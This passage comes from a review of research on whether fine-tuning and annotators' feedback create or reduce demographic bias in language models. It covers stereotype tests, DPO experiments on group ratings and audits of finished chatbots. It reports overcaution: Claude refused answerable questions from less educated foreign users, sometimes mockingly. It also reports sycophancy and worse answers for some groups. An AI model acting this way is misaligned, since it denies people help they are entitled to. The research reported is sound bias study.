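They then fine-tuned the model further on 431 examples that treated "black" and "white" as races, which lowered the rate to about 42%. Training only the early layers on these examples also lowered agreement with open stereotypes from 61.1% to 11.5%. But the examples did more than clarify the two words' meaning; one answer, for instance, described how Black and White employees experience workplace policies differently because of corporate bias. Training on such text could teach a model to avoid stereotypes in general, so this second experiment is weaker evidence for race blindness.

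The 61.1% starting point is also a reason not to generalize about fine-tuned models. The 8B model agreed with open stereotypes far more often than the 70B model, although Meta had fine-tuned both.

### How expert the model takes the user to be

Hidden differences can also exist inside a model without appearing in its answers. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, measured how expert a model takes its user to be. They wrote some sentences typical of experts ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and others typical of beginners, and averaged the model's activations for each set. The difference between the two averages is a direction, $e$, that points from beginner to expert. The expertise score for a user is

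$$E = h \cdot \frac{e}{\|e\|}$$

where $h$ is the model's activation at the end of the user's self-description. The score is higher when the activation lies further in the expert direction.

To check that this direction affected the answers, the researchers changed the model's activations while it was writing. The reading level of the answers rose when they added the direction and fell when they subtracted it. They measured reading level by combining two standard formulas based on word length, sentence length and the share of uncommon words.

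Researchers asked three small models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B) 2,000 work questions from 20 occupations, adding a line in which the user stated a characteristic such as race, gender or income. To study fine-tuning, they compared the base and instruction-tuned versions using prompts that also stated the user's occupation.

Instruction tuning generally raised the expertise scores but left the order of the demographic groups largely unchanged. The scores measure the model's internal estimate of the user's expertise, so higher scores do not mean that its answers became more expert. The rise is also hard to interpret because fine-tuning can change the scale of a model's activations. The stable order is better evidence that differences between groups survived.

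Those differences did not follow one consistent prejudice. When users stated only a demographic characteristic, the tuned Gemma-2-2B gave White and Black users higher scores than Hispanic and Asian users. Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. Its score for White users fell after tuning, which was an exception to the stable order.

The reading level of the answers was fairly even across race and gender before and after tuning. Tuning introduced a gap by income, with simpler answers for users who said their income was low. It also widened the differences by age and education, two traits the researchers consider relevant to expertise. A nurse who mentions a low income has no less medical knowledge than a better-paid colleague, so a simpler answer could leave out something useful. But reading-level formulas do not measure content, and a clear answer in short sentences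 may be just as good.

Fuentes and Mueller also had the tuned models decide whether to hire applicants, using 111 résumés with names that suggested different races and genders. Hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups. Llama accepted about 95% of every group, which left little room for a gap, and the margins of error for Gemma-2-2B were about nine percentage points either way. The models' internal scores did not differ significantly by group in this task either, according to the paper's appendix, although the paper presents the result as a case where equal decisions conceal unequal internal scores. The evidence for hidden differences therefore comes from the work questions, not the hiring test.

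### Whether the findings conflict

Fine-tuning reduced stereotypes in some of these tests and left them unchanged or increased them in others.

| Study | Models compared | Sign of the group | What the test measured | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues | After SFT and after reinforcement learning | Stored name | Gender stereotypes in answers to the user | Much lower |
| Hofmann and colleagues | GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | Race named | Traits associated with the group | More favorable |
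| Hofmann and colleagues | GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | AAE text | Traits associated with the speaker | No clear change |
| Sun and colleagues | Base and fine-tuned | "Black" and "white" in a statement to rate | Agreement with a stereotype | Much lower |
| Sun and colleagues | Base and fine-tuned | "Black" and "white" in a word task | Links with negative words | Higher |
| Fuentes and Mueller | Base and instruction-tuned | Stated identity | Internal estimate of expertise | Order mostly unchanged |

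The same model can produce all of these results. A chatbot might give Ashley and Brian the same career advice and praise African Americans when asked about them, yet still associate an AAE speaker with low-status jobs. Only the career advice concerns how it treats the user. A model's associations with a writer matter when an employer uses it to screen applicants, but they may matter much less when that writer asks it to convert euros into dollars.

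Names and dialect also differ in how clearly they signal a group. In the word task, names that suggest race had nearly the opposite effect from the ambiguous colors, so a fine-tuned model may respond to a name much as it does to a stated identity. Haq and Saldías's refusal results fit this explanation, since stating a Black identity may have triggered a caution that writing in AAE did not. But Sun and colleagues did not test dialect, and a model can detect AAE without treating it as a sign of race.

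The evidence that fine-tuning worsens hidden stereotypes is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it reduces open ones. The only significant increase comes from a task in which the model's answers probably reflected associations with colors, and Hofmann and colleagues found no clear change for dialect. Even so, a good result on names does not show that dialect prejudice is gone.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of preference fine-tuning on hidden stereotypes. OpenAI could test that effect by giving its models the same requests in AAE and SAE before and after reinforcement learning and applying its net measure to the answers. The results would be harder to interpret than those for names, because the two prompts would no longer be identical. If the earlier model misunderstood more of the AAE requests, some of the improvement would come from better comprehension. The researchers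 would therefore first have to exclude requests that either model misread.

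## Training experiments: changing whose feedback the model learns from

Researchers train copies of the same model on different groups' judgments and keep everything else fixed, because comparing a model before and after fine-tuning cannot isolate the annotators' effect.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, varied whose feedback a model learned from, using ratings from 1,095 people in the US and Germany. Each participant rated five answers for toxicity, stereotypical gender bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings in total. The prompts all concerned gender and came from datasets used to test models for bias and harmful content. The answers came from an "uncensored" model, one without the usual safety training, which was sometimes told to answer as, for example, an empathetic person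 or someone who believes in patriarchy. The participants therefore saw a wider range of answers than a developer would get by sampling one ordinary chatbot several times.

### How the groups' ratings differed

According to the paper, men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages are changes in odds, which makes the differences sound larger than they are. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If half of the women agree that an answer is toxic, their odds of agreeing are 1, and the men's odds would be 0.82, a probability of 45%.

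The table converts the paper's main results in the same way. It assumes that 50% of the comparison group agrees with each description.

| Group | Comparison group | Description of the answer | Odds ratio | Share of the group that would agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxic | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men | Women | Stereotyped | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotionally aware | 1.27 | 56% |
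| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitive | 1.28 | 56% |
| Black participants | White participants | Emotionally aware | 1.44 | 59% |
| Black participants | White participants | Sensitive | 1.58 | 61% |

These differences are 5 to 11 percentage points. People within each group also disagreed a great deal. On toxicity, agreement within the six groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

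Different annotator characteristics seem to matter for different judgments. Gender predicted the toxicity ratings and ethnicity did not, while the reverse was true for emotional awareness. In *Whose Preferences?* (2024), annotators' age, politics and education had significant effects on whether they personally found something unfair. When the annotators instead predicted what the average American would think, every characteristic in the study except gender had a significant effect. Asking annotators to speak for the public therefore does not remove the influence of their own backgrounds.

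### Models trained on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train separate copies of seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on feedback from women or men, liberals or conservatives, and White or Black participants. Within each comparison, both groups supplied the same number of ratings. GPT-4o mini rated the toxicity of each trained model's answers from 0 to 1 and marked whether each answer was emotionally aware.

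Models trained on women's feedback scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' feedback gave emotionally aware answers about 5 percentage points more often than those trained on conservatives' feedback, and models trained on White people's feedback did so about 5 points more often than those trained on Black people's. All three differences were statistically significant when the researchers combined results from the seven models. The effects were specific to the quality people rated. For instance, training on women's toxicity ratings did not significantly change emotional awareness.

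This is good evidence that the choice of annotators can affect a model's behavior, but the effect is modest even though the experiment compares extremes. A developer would be more likely to raise the share of women from 30% to 50% than from zero to 100%. If the effect were proportional to the share, the smaller change would lower the toxicity score by only 0.007.

The result for Black and White feedback is harder to interpret. Black participants had rated the answers as more emotionally aware, yet the models trained on their feedback scored lower on that quality than those trained on White feedback. Generosity alone cannot explain this, because raising every answer's rating would not change their order. The groups may have ranked some answers differently, perhaps because they understood emotional awareness differently. GPT-4o mini scored all the models by a single standard. Two human experts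 agreed with its scores 85% of the time, but they checked only 50 answers, and the researchers did not ask Black participants to judge the trained models. Occhipinti and colleagues found that language models not given a demographic profile generally match White annotators' ratings best, so GPT-4o mini may have favored the models trained on White feedback.

Other differences between the groups could also have affected the results. The 138 Black participants gave at most 690 ratings of each quality, and each person rated a random selection of answers, so the two groups did not judge exactly the same ones. If most of the Black participants lived in the US while the White participants were split between the US and Germany, some of the apparent effect of ethnicity could be due to country.

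The study's main limitation is that it measured the tone and toxicity of answers, not how well the models served each user group. A less toxic model might be better for everyone, or it might refuse harmless questions from some users more often. Accuracy on a general-knowledge test did not change in a consistent direction, but that test does not separate results by user group. The experiment therefore shows that annotators' preferences can influence a model, but not that they create or close a gap in how well it serves different groups.

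### Rating scales and disagreement

The same study tested several technical choices, using toxicity ratings from all participants. Some had larger effects than the annotators' gender did.

| Comparison (less toxic result first) | Difference in toxicity score | Equal amounts of data? |
|---|---|---|
| Women's feedback or men's | 0.035 | Yes |
| Five-point scale or agree/disagree | 0.044 | No |
| Averaged ratings or majority vote | 0.071 | Yes |
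| All individual ratings or majority vote | 0.084 | No |
| All individual ratings or unanimous ones only | 0.203 | No |
| DPO or GRPO, with emotional awareness as a second goal | 0.139 | Yes |

GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, is a reinforcement learning method that compares the rewards of several answers to the same prompt.

Ali and colleagues conclude that preserving disagreement reduces toxicity 53% more than a majority vote does. However, keeping every rating gave the model 5,475 ratings to learn from, while a majority vote left only 1,761, one for each answer. People disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers, so requiring unanimity would have left only about 260. The small effect of training on unanimous ratings may reflect this lack of data.

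Averaging is a fairer comparison with majority voting because both leave one rating per answer. Averaging reduced toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as keeping all the ratings (0.242) and clearly more than majority voting (0.158). The amount of data therefore cannot fully explain why keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity more than majority voting did.

Majority voting probably did badly because each answer had only about three raters, who chose among five options. If one strongly disagreed that an answer was toxic, one disagreed and one was neutral, there was no majority, and the researchers broke the tie at random. Averaging would have given "disagree", a sensible summary of the three. Consistent with this explanation, majority voting did little better than picking one person's rating at random, which reduced toxicity by 0.146. With 50 raters per answer, a majority vote could perform much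 better.

The comparison of rating scales has a similar problem. The researchers collected only five-point ratings and converted them afterwards, so the result does not show how people would have answered if given only two options. The two-option version also contained less data because it dropped every neutral rating.

Less toxicity on average also does not mean that minority views had more influence, because the larger group still supplies most of the ratings. *MixDPO* (2026) offers more direct evidence about subgroups. It modifies ordinary DPO, which assumes that every preference is equally strong, by letting the strength vary. On judgments held back from training, from PRISM and Zhang and colleagues' dataset, MixDPO matched subgroups' choices better than ordinary DPO did, without doing worse on average. But the test measured how much more probability a model gave to the answers people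 had preferred, not whether the model wrote better answers for them.

### Hidden stereotypes under three training methods

Barnhart and colleagues changed the training method and the data, rather than the annotators, to test whether preference fine-tuning could remove the hidden stereotypes that Hofmann and colleagues had found in finished models. They trained Llama 3 8B on Anthropic's early preference data with DPO, ORPO and RLOO. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) learns from preference pairs, as DPO does, but needs no reference model. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) is a reinforcement learning method that scores several new answers with a reward model and compares each score with the average of the others.

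The next table gives the models' matched-guise scores, averaged over texts with matched and unmatched meanings. A positive score means the model associates that type of trait with AAE. The last column is the score for unfavorable traits minus the score for favorable ones, so a higher number means a more negative view of AAE speakers.

| Model | Unfavorable traits | Neutral traits | Favorable traits | Unfavorable minus favorable |
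|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.353 | −0.025 | 0.230 | 0.123 |
| After DPO | 0.551 | −0.031 | 0.238 | 0.313 |
| After ORPO | 0.606 | 0.070 | 0.371 | 0.235 |
| After RLOO | 0.426 | 0.003 | 0.281 | 0.145 |
| Meta's Llama 3 Instruct | 0.152 | −0.146 | −0.029 | 0.181 |

The base model linked both very unfavorable and very favorable traits with AAE, and it linked neutral traits slightly with SAE. This pattern persisted under all three methods, which is why Barnhart and colleagues describe the changes as marginal. It also persisted with longer training and with two other preference datasets. Mistral, another base model, started with a different pattern and also kept it.

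The stable pattern is less reassuring than it seems, because the link between AAE and unfavorable traits became stronger with every method. After DPO, the difference between unfavorable and favorable traits was two and a half times as large as before. DPO also strengthened the link between AAE and low-prestige jobs, with the score for low-prestige jobs minus the score for high-prestige ones rising from 0.10 to 0.43. Some of this could be chance, since each method was run only once and Yahia and colleagues found that a different random seed alone can change stereotype scores considerably.

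Open associations, measured by naming a racial group, changed more than hidden ones, but not clearly for the better. After DPO, all three types of trait became less associated with Black people, including the favorable ones. The open scores are also less reliable because they depend on eight labels, such as "African-American" and "Caucasian", instead of thousands of tweets.

The experiment is weak evidence that hidden stereotypes resist preference fine-tuning in general, because two of the methods, ORPO and RLOO, did not improve the model's answers and so were unlikely to improve its hidden associations. The researchers scored 1,000 answers from each model with two reward models. DPO scored higher than the base model on both, while ORPO and RLOO scored about the same as the base model on one and slightly worse on the other.

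Llama 3 Instruct, which Meta trained far more extensively, did much better on both reward models. It linked most traits with SAE. Barnhart and colleagues interpret this as a new bias, but a shift that affects flattering and insulting words alike is not necessarily prejudice. The difference between unfavorable and favorable traits was somewhat larger in Instruct than in the base model, but smaller than after DPO.

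### Whether SFT makes associations harder to change

Barnhart and colleagues also conclude that SFT "calcifies" a model's biases. They trained one copy of Llama 3 on 100,000 SFT examples before DPO and compared it with the copy that went straight to DPO. The average score for openly named groups changed by 0.365 without SFT and by 0.032 with it. Hidden trait associations in matched texts also changed less with SFT.

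The two DPO runs differed in more than SFT, however. According to the paper, the run without SFT updated the model after every 8 examples and the run with SFT after every 16, so the run with SFT made about half as many updates. The runs also used different optimizers, the procedures that turn errors into changes in a model's parameters. Mistral's associations moved little too, and its run used the same optimizer as the run with SFT and also updated after every 16 examples. The researchers acknowledge that their settings could explain some of the difference between Mistral and Llama. The settings could also explain some of the apparent effect of SFT. Nearly all chatbots go through SFT before preference training, so the experiment is worth repeating with identical settings.

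### Preference data translated into AAE

If hidden stereotypes persist because preference data contain so little AAE, adding more might reduce them. Barnhart and colleagues had GPT-3.5 translate the prompts and answers in 74,806 of Anthropic's examples into AAE. They trained one copy of Llama 3 on the translations alone and another on an equal mixture of translated and original data.

| Preference data used for DPO | Change in trait scores | Change in job scores |
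|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.175 | −0.022 |
| Half translated into AAE | 0.106 | 0.139 |
| All translated into AAE | 0.157 | 0.194 |

*Average changes in matched texts. Positive numbers mean a stronger link with AAE.*

Training on AAE made job titles in general more likely after AAE text, but it did not remove the overall pattern of stereotypes. Barnhart and colleagues suggest that longer training of this kind might shift the associations further. However, this would not help much if low-status jobs shifted toward AAE as much as high-status ones.

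Both answers in each translated pair were in AAE, so the training could teach the model to prefer polite AAE to rude AAE, but it could not teach the model to treat AAE and SAE speakers equally. To teach equal treatment, a developer might give the model the same request in both dialects and reject answers that treat one writer as less capable.

The translations were also produced by a machine, and their AAE may differ from what people write. The judgments still came from Anthropic's original annotators, so the experiment changed the language of the feedback but not whose feedback it was. All the training used LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Full training might change the associations more.

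### National preferences in neutral conversations

Annotators could also pass on preferences unrelated to the conversations they rate. *Do LLMs learn hidden preferences from neutral feedback*, a small Stanford study, tested this by comparing feedback from people in different countries. The researchers took about 600 preference pairs per country from PRISM participants in the US, the UK, Chile and Mexico, leaving out conversations about values or controversial topics. They used DPO to train a separate copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on each country's pairs, and then gave each copy 2,556 survey questions on subjects such as religion and environmental policy.

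No copy was reliably closer to the opinions of the country whose feedback it was trained on. All four matched American and British opinion best, with similarity scores of about 0.74, compared with 0.70 to 0.72 for Chile and Mexico. The copy trained on Chilean feedback matched Chilean opinion slightly less well than it matched the other countries' opinions on average. The original model's tendencies seem to have mattered more than the 600 pairs.

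The two models' styles differed slightly. The model trained on American feedback used more colons, and the one trained on British feedback used more question marks. But only 3 of 22 features differed reliably, and chance alone would produce about one such difference. A simple classifier told the two models' answers apart with 53% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

The author calls the work "purely preliminary and exploratory", and it cannot rule out an effect in a larger model with more data. It was inspired by research in which a model trained on number sequences written by another model picked up that model's preference for owls. Anthropic found that such preferences did not reliably pass between models built from different base models, which suggests that the number sequences carried patterns specific to one model. Human annotators share no base model with the chatbot they rate,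 so this research gives little reason to expect the same effect from their feedback.

### Equal training, unequal gains

Opinions transfer much more clearly when the training data express them. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models to answer as 13 American groups would, with a separate copy for each group. They took questions from Pew Research Center surveys and had a language model write replies arguing for each possible answer. In each training pair, the preferred reply argued for the group's most common answer and the rejected reply argued for a different one. Democrats and Republicans, for example, each had 28,170 pairs based on the same questions.

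The researchers then tested the models on 265 new questions. On questions where two groups' most common answers differed, the original models chose a given group's answer 29.1% of the time. The table shows how often the trained copies chose that group's answer.

| Training method | Copy trained on the same group | Copy trained on another group |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 37.7% | 30.3% |
| DPO | 40.6% | 28.0% |

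DPO on a group's own opinions raised the model's match with that group by 11.5 points, while DPO on another group's opinions lowered it by about 1 point. The gap between the groups therefore came mostly from the gain for the group whose opinions were used. SFT on only the preferred replies had a similar but weaker effect. Because both methods used the same data, this is unusually direct evidence that preference fine-tuning can encode one group's views more strongly than SFT.

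Equal amounts of data did not produce equal gains. Even with its own copy, a group's match with its model improved by different amounts:

| Comparison | Extra gain for the first group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats and Republicans | 6.1 points | 1.3 to 11.4 |
| Women and men | 6.3 points | 2.5 to 9.9 |
| Never-married and married or partnered people | 3.6 points | 0.1 to 6.7 |

Democrats were ahead before training and moved further ahead, while women started behind men and overtook them. Differences by income and education were too uncertain to interpret. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the original models already leaned toward Democratic views, which would make Republican views harder to teach, but they did not test this. If they are right, equal shares of the training data would not be enough to serve every group equally well.

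The training also changed how the models responded to users who gave no sign of their politics. The researchers gave them Reddit posts describing conflicts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Copies trained on Democratic opinions affirmed the poster more than copies trained on Republican opinions, by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. They were also less likely than the original models to give up a correct answer when the user questioned it. Such changes could affect users of any party.

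This experiment comes closest to measuring how the source of feedback affects different groups, but it uses agreement with survey answers as its measure. A Republican who asks for help with a tax form needs correct instructions more than a model that shares Republican opinions. The preferred replies also came from each group's majority survey answers rather than from people rating chatbot answers, so minority opinions within a group had no influence. Zhao and colleagues trained each copy only once, although the political and gender results held in all four base models.

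### The experiment that is still missing

No published experiment seems to have trained a model on ratings from different groups of real annotators and then measured how useful its answers are to users from each group. Chakraborty and colleagues varied the mix of two groups and measured the result for each, but they used simulated annotators and tested reward models. Ali and colleagues used real annotators but did not measure results by user group.

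The missing experiment would need two copies of a model and two groups of users. Let $Q(f, u)$ be the quality of the answers that users in group $u$ receive from the copy trained on feedback from group $f$. The annotators' effect on the gap between groups A and B is

$$[Q(A,A) - Q(A,B)] - [Q(B,A) - Q(B,B)]$$

Suppose a model trained on SAE speakers' feedback gives good answers to 80% of SAE users' questions and 72% of AAE users' questions. When it is trained on AAE speakers' feedback instead, the figures are 79% and 76%. The gap shrinks from 8 points to 3, so the choice of annotators accounts for 5 points. The remaining 3 would need another explanation, such as a shortage of AAE in pretraining.

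Both groups of annotators would have to judge the same answers, and the researchers would need to repeat the training with several random seeds. Ali and colleagues already have ratings and a training procedure that could serve as a starting point. They could recruit new participants from each group to ask the trained models their own questions and rate the answers without knowing whose feedback each model had learned from.

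## Audits of finished models: who gets worse answers

An audit of a finished model can measure the answers users receive, but it cannot show which stage of training caused a gap or whether it came from the instructions a company adds to its product.

### Biographies before test questions

The starkest results come from *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024), which tested OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023), Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus (2024) and Meta's Llama 3 8B (2024). It put a short user biography before multiple-choice questions and compared the answers with those the models gave without one. The questions were 1,000 science exam questions from the SciQ dataset and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions.

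The main experiment used four user biographies. Two described scientists, one from Boston and one from Mumbai whose English was "not so perfect". The other two described people with little schooling, Jimmy from a small town in Texas and Alexei from a Russian village. On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for the less educated users and the non-native speakers than without a biography. On SciQ, the drops were clearest for Claude and not significant for GPT-4. Accuracy generally fell most for Alexei, who was both less educated and a non-native speaker.

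Jimmy and the Boston scientist differ in hobbies, region and grammar as well as education. A more controlled experiment used two pairs of biographies, one American and one Iranian. The biographies in each pair had very similar wording and identical hobbies, so the two users differed only in education. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and test | No biography | US, more educated | Iran, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, less educated |
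|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
| Claude, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.1 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 48.4 | 45.7 | 50.1 |

Claude's accuracy dropped much more for users who were both less educated and Iranian than for users with only one of these traits. On SciQ, it was 2.4 points lower for the less educated American than for the educated American, and no lower for the educated Iranian. If the two effects were additive, accuracy for the less educated Iranian would have been about 92%, but it was 69%. Claude failed to give a correct answer seven times as often for this user as for a user who gave no biography.

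The results for the other two models fit the paper's title less well. GPT-4 stayed within two points of its score without a biography. Llama lost 12 to 23 points on SciQ whoever the user was, did worse for the educated American than for the less educated one, and became more accurate on TruthfulQA with every biography. This looks more like a small model reacting to extra text than one underperforming for particular people. With another set of less educated users, from the US, Iran and China, GPT-4 did lose two to three points on SciQ, but the loss was about the same for each country.

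Among highly educated users, country alone made little difference to GPT-4's and Llama's answers. Claude's accuracy on TruthfulQA, however, was 76% for an Iranian man and 72% for an Iranian woman, compared with 79% to 82% for American and Chinese users. The researchers adapted the user biographies from real PhD students' web pages, and the wording differed by country, so nationality may not explain the whole difference. The male and female versions differed only in the name, and Claude was about two percentage points less accurate for the women on average. OpenAI's study of GPT-4o mini found no significant difference in answer quality by users' names.

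### Withheld and condescending answers

Claude refused to answer 10.9% of questions from foreign users with little education, compared with 3.6% when no user biography was given, 3.0% for less educated Americans and 3.8% for highly educated foreigners. GPT-4 and Llama refused less than 2% of the time for every user type. The accuracy figures count refusals as incorrect, so some of Claude's lost accuracy comes from refusals rather than mistakes.

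Claude often withheld answers it could evidently give. When the user's biography described a less educated Russian, it declined to say which type of bomb releases much of its energy as heat, but it correctly answered "nuclear" when given no biography. It also refused to answer such users' questions about anatomy, women's health, drugs, Judaism and the September 11 attacks. In other cases it said the subject was too technical for someone from a small village and that it "would not want to guess and possibly mislead you".

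The researchers read the refusals and found condescending, patronizing or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users and for the other models. Weighting American and foreign users equally, that is about 3% of all Claude's replies to less educated users. Some of the paper's examples give the right answer in imitation broken English, such as "Bar graph is right answer". If the researchers scored these as refusals, their results understate how often Claude gave these users correct information, although the tone is still insulting.

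Part of the apparent mockery may come from Claude confusing its role with that of the person in the biography. When asked about inflation, it replied that "in my village" people do not worry about such things. This would affect a reader in much the same way as mockery, but it might need a different remedy.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely introduce themselves this way and that the study's machine-written biographies are caricatures, which may exaggerate the results. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* found its largest gaps with very explicit cues, which is another reason for caution.

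### Newer models

Poole-Dayan and colleagues published their study in conference proceedings in March 2026, but its results still cover the same three older models. There seems to be no direct replication on the leading models of 2026. The closest study, *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), put a one-sentence description of the user before factual questions and tested six models, including two from 2025, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1.

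Some descriptions suited the question and others were chosen at random; in one random pairing, an aspiring shipbroker asked about a German biologist. The table compares accuracy with no description to accuracy with a random one, on general trivia and biomedical research questions.

| Model | Trivia, no description | Trivia, random user | Biomedical, no description | Biomedical, random user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
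| Claude 3 Sonnet | 87.6% | 60.0% | 40.2% | 18.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.8% | 92.3% | 53.2% | 44.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89.1% | 88.3% | 49.4% | 45.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 45.1% | 41.8% |

The newer models were almost unaffected on trivia but still lost three to nine points on the biomedical questions. In many failures, the model treated the user's background as a limit on what to discuss. When a professional swimmer from Colombia asked who invented the hovercraft, one model declined to answer because the question seemed unrelated to swimming.

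The researchers also varied the user's apparent reading level, but only for three Claude models. Claude 3 Sonnet often lectured users described as credulous. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had largely stopped doing this, but it was still less accurate for users with a lower apparent reading level. On difficult science questions, its accuracy was 48.5% for users at the lowest level and 53.8% for those at the highest. The user descriptions were all in ordinary English and did not systematically vary nationality, so this experiment did not test the combination that affected Claude 3 Opus most.

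The researchers told the model to be an objective question-answering assistant in all the runs behind these figures. On another set of factual questions, a random description changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy by 22% of its original value without that instruction and by 0.3% with it. A company can therefore alter a gap of this kind without retraining the model, which is another reason an audit of a product provides little evidence about its annotators.

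Real users reveal more about themselves through how they write than through biographies. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* used real conversations to signal users' identities, and tested models including Qwen3 32B, from 2025, and the older Llama 3 70B. Llama 3 70B more often advised Black users than White users to see a doctor about the same symptoms. The study measured consistency, not correctness, so this does not show which group got the better advice. For the medical and legal topics, the researchers selected the questions each model was least certain about, which probably made its answers easier to sway.

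The evidence on non-native English covers many more models. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (*Lost in Translation*, 2026) took writing requests that Chinese speakers had sent to chatbots and had a language model translate them into English at four levels of skill. They varied content, organization, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling, punctuation and formatting), then gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open models. Another model rated the replies from 1 to 5 after seeing a good translation of the original request.

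Each one-level improvement in an aspect of the English raised the rating by 0.04 to 0.14 points, while a tenfold increase in model size raised it by about 0.21 points. Moving from the lowest level to the highest on one aspect could therefore raise the rating by up to twice as much as the increase in model size.

Content and mechanics had the largest effects. The content effect is less surprising, because the lowest level called for vague or off-topic ideas, and a vague request would get a worse reply from anyone. The penalty for spelling and punctuation is better evidence of unequal service. The models did not copy spelling and grammar mistakes, but they did mirror weak organization and limited vocabulary, which doesn't help someone who wants to sound fluent. The ratings are only a rough guide to quality, since they correlated at 0.55 with people's judgments. In addition, no non-native speaker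 wrote the English prompts.

### Speakers rate replies to their own English

Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, collected real informal letters, posts and messages by speakers of ten varieties of English and had GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 reply. Two varieties were standard American and standard British English, and the other eight were African American, Indian, Irish, Jamaican, Kenyan, Nigerian, Scottish and Singaporean English. Native speakers of each variety, rather than an automatic judge, rated the replies on five-point scales, producing 879 rated examples.

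When GPT-3.5 simply replied, speakers of the eight other varieties rated its answers as 25% more demeaning, 19% more stereotyping and 15% more condescending than speakers of the two standard varieties did. They also rated its comprehension 9% worse, but they rated its answers about 10% more respectful. These percentages compare average scores, so a rise from 2 to 2.5 would count as 25%.

African American English (AAE) was a partial exception. Its speakers found the replies more condescending than speakers of the standard varieties did, but not more stereotyping. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have worked specifically on AAE, though they have no evidence that it did. The groups may also have used the scales differently. Each group rated replies to its own texts, which were Reddit posts for the standard varieties, tweets for AAE and personal letters for several others. Without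 matched pairs, part of any gap could come from the raters or the topics.

GPT-3.5's replies kept 78% of the grammatical and lexical features counted in the standard American texts, but only 16% of those in the Indian texts and 3% of those in the AAE texts. Asking it to match the writer's style increased stereotyping by 9% and reduced comprehension by 6%. One Singaporean rater called an exaggerated attempt at Singlish "slightly cringeworthy".

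When both models were told to imitate the writers, GPT-4 understood them better than GPT-3.5 did, but stereotyping in its replies was 18% higher. Stereotyping rose more for the standard varieties (39%) than for the others (14%), so the gap narrowed because replies to the better-served group worsened more. The researchers tested GPT-4 only when it was instructed to imitate the writers, so the results do not show how it treated these speakers by default.

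### A shopping assistant in six dialects

Harvey and colleagues audited Amazon's Rufus, testing a product in use rather than a model in isolation. They started with questions that Amazon had suggested or had reported shoppers asking, and used rule-based software to produce versions in AAE and in Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. They then removed capitals and punctuation and added typos. This gave 720 prompts, which they entered by hand in the Amazon app.

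Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers in AAE, Indian English and Singaporean English than in Standard American English (SAE). In Indian and Singaporean English, it also more often asked for clarification or said it lacked the information. Typos made the results worse, most clearly for Singaporean English. The omitted "is" that caused many failures is common in AAE and Singaporean English but not in Indian English, so it cannot explain the gap for Indian English. The lack of a significant difference for Chicano English is weak evidence of equal performance, because the software left many of those prompts unchanged.

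The researchers did not use existing tweets because, in the collection behind Hofmann and colleagues' matched-guise tests, crowdworkers had often made the SAE versions more formal. Among tweets with common swear words, the AAE original contained more swearing than its SAE version over 10% of the time. Some of the hidden prejudice measured with those pairs could therefore be a reaction to swearing or informality.

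Harvey and colleagues tested whether outsiders could study Rufus without typing every question by building an imitation from GPT-4o mini and instructions that someone claimed to have extracted from Rufus. The imitation expressed uncertainty on the same prompts as Rufus more than 90% of the time, and it also expressed more uncertainty in the minority dialects. This extra uncertainty can therefore arise without Amazon's own model and search system. The imitation had no product information, so the researchers could not use it to find what caused the wrong answers.

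### Whether annotators' ratings explain the gaps

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that human feedback contributed to their results. Annotators who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm what they already believe. A reward model could then learn to favor less accurate answers for users who seem less educated, if the prompts in its training data hinted at who was judging. Prompts could do so in data like Anthropic's early collection, where annotators rated their own conversations. The researchers also suggest that training may have discouraged Claude from answering people it might misinform.

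The researchers tested neither idea, and they name bias in the training data as another possible cause. Rewarding models for comforting errors might explain why a model repeats misconceptions to Jimmy, but it does not explain why Claude refuses to tell someone when ovulation occurs.

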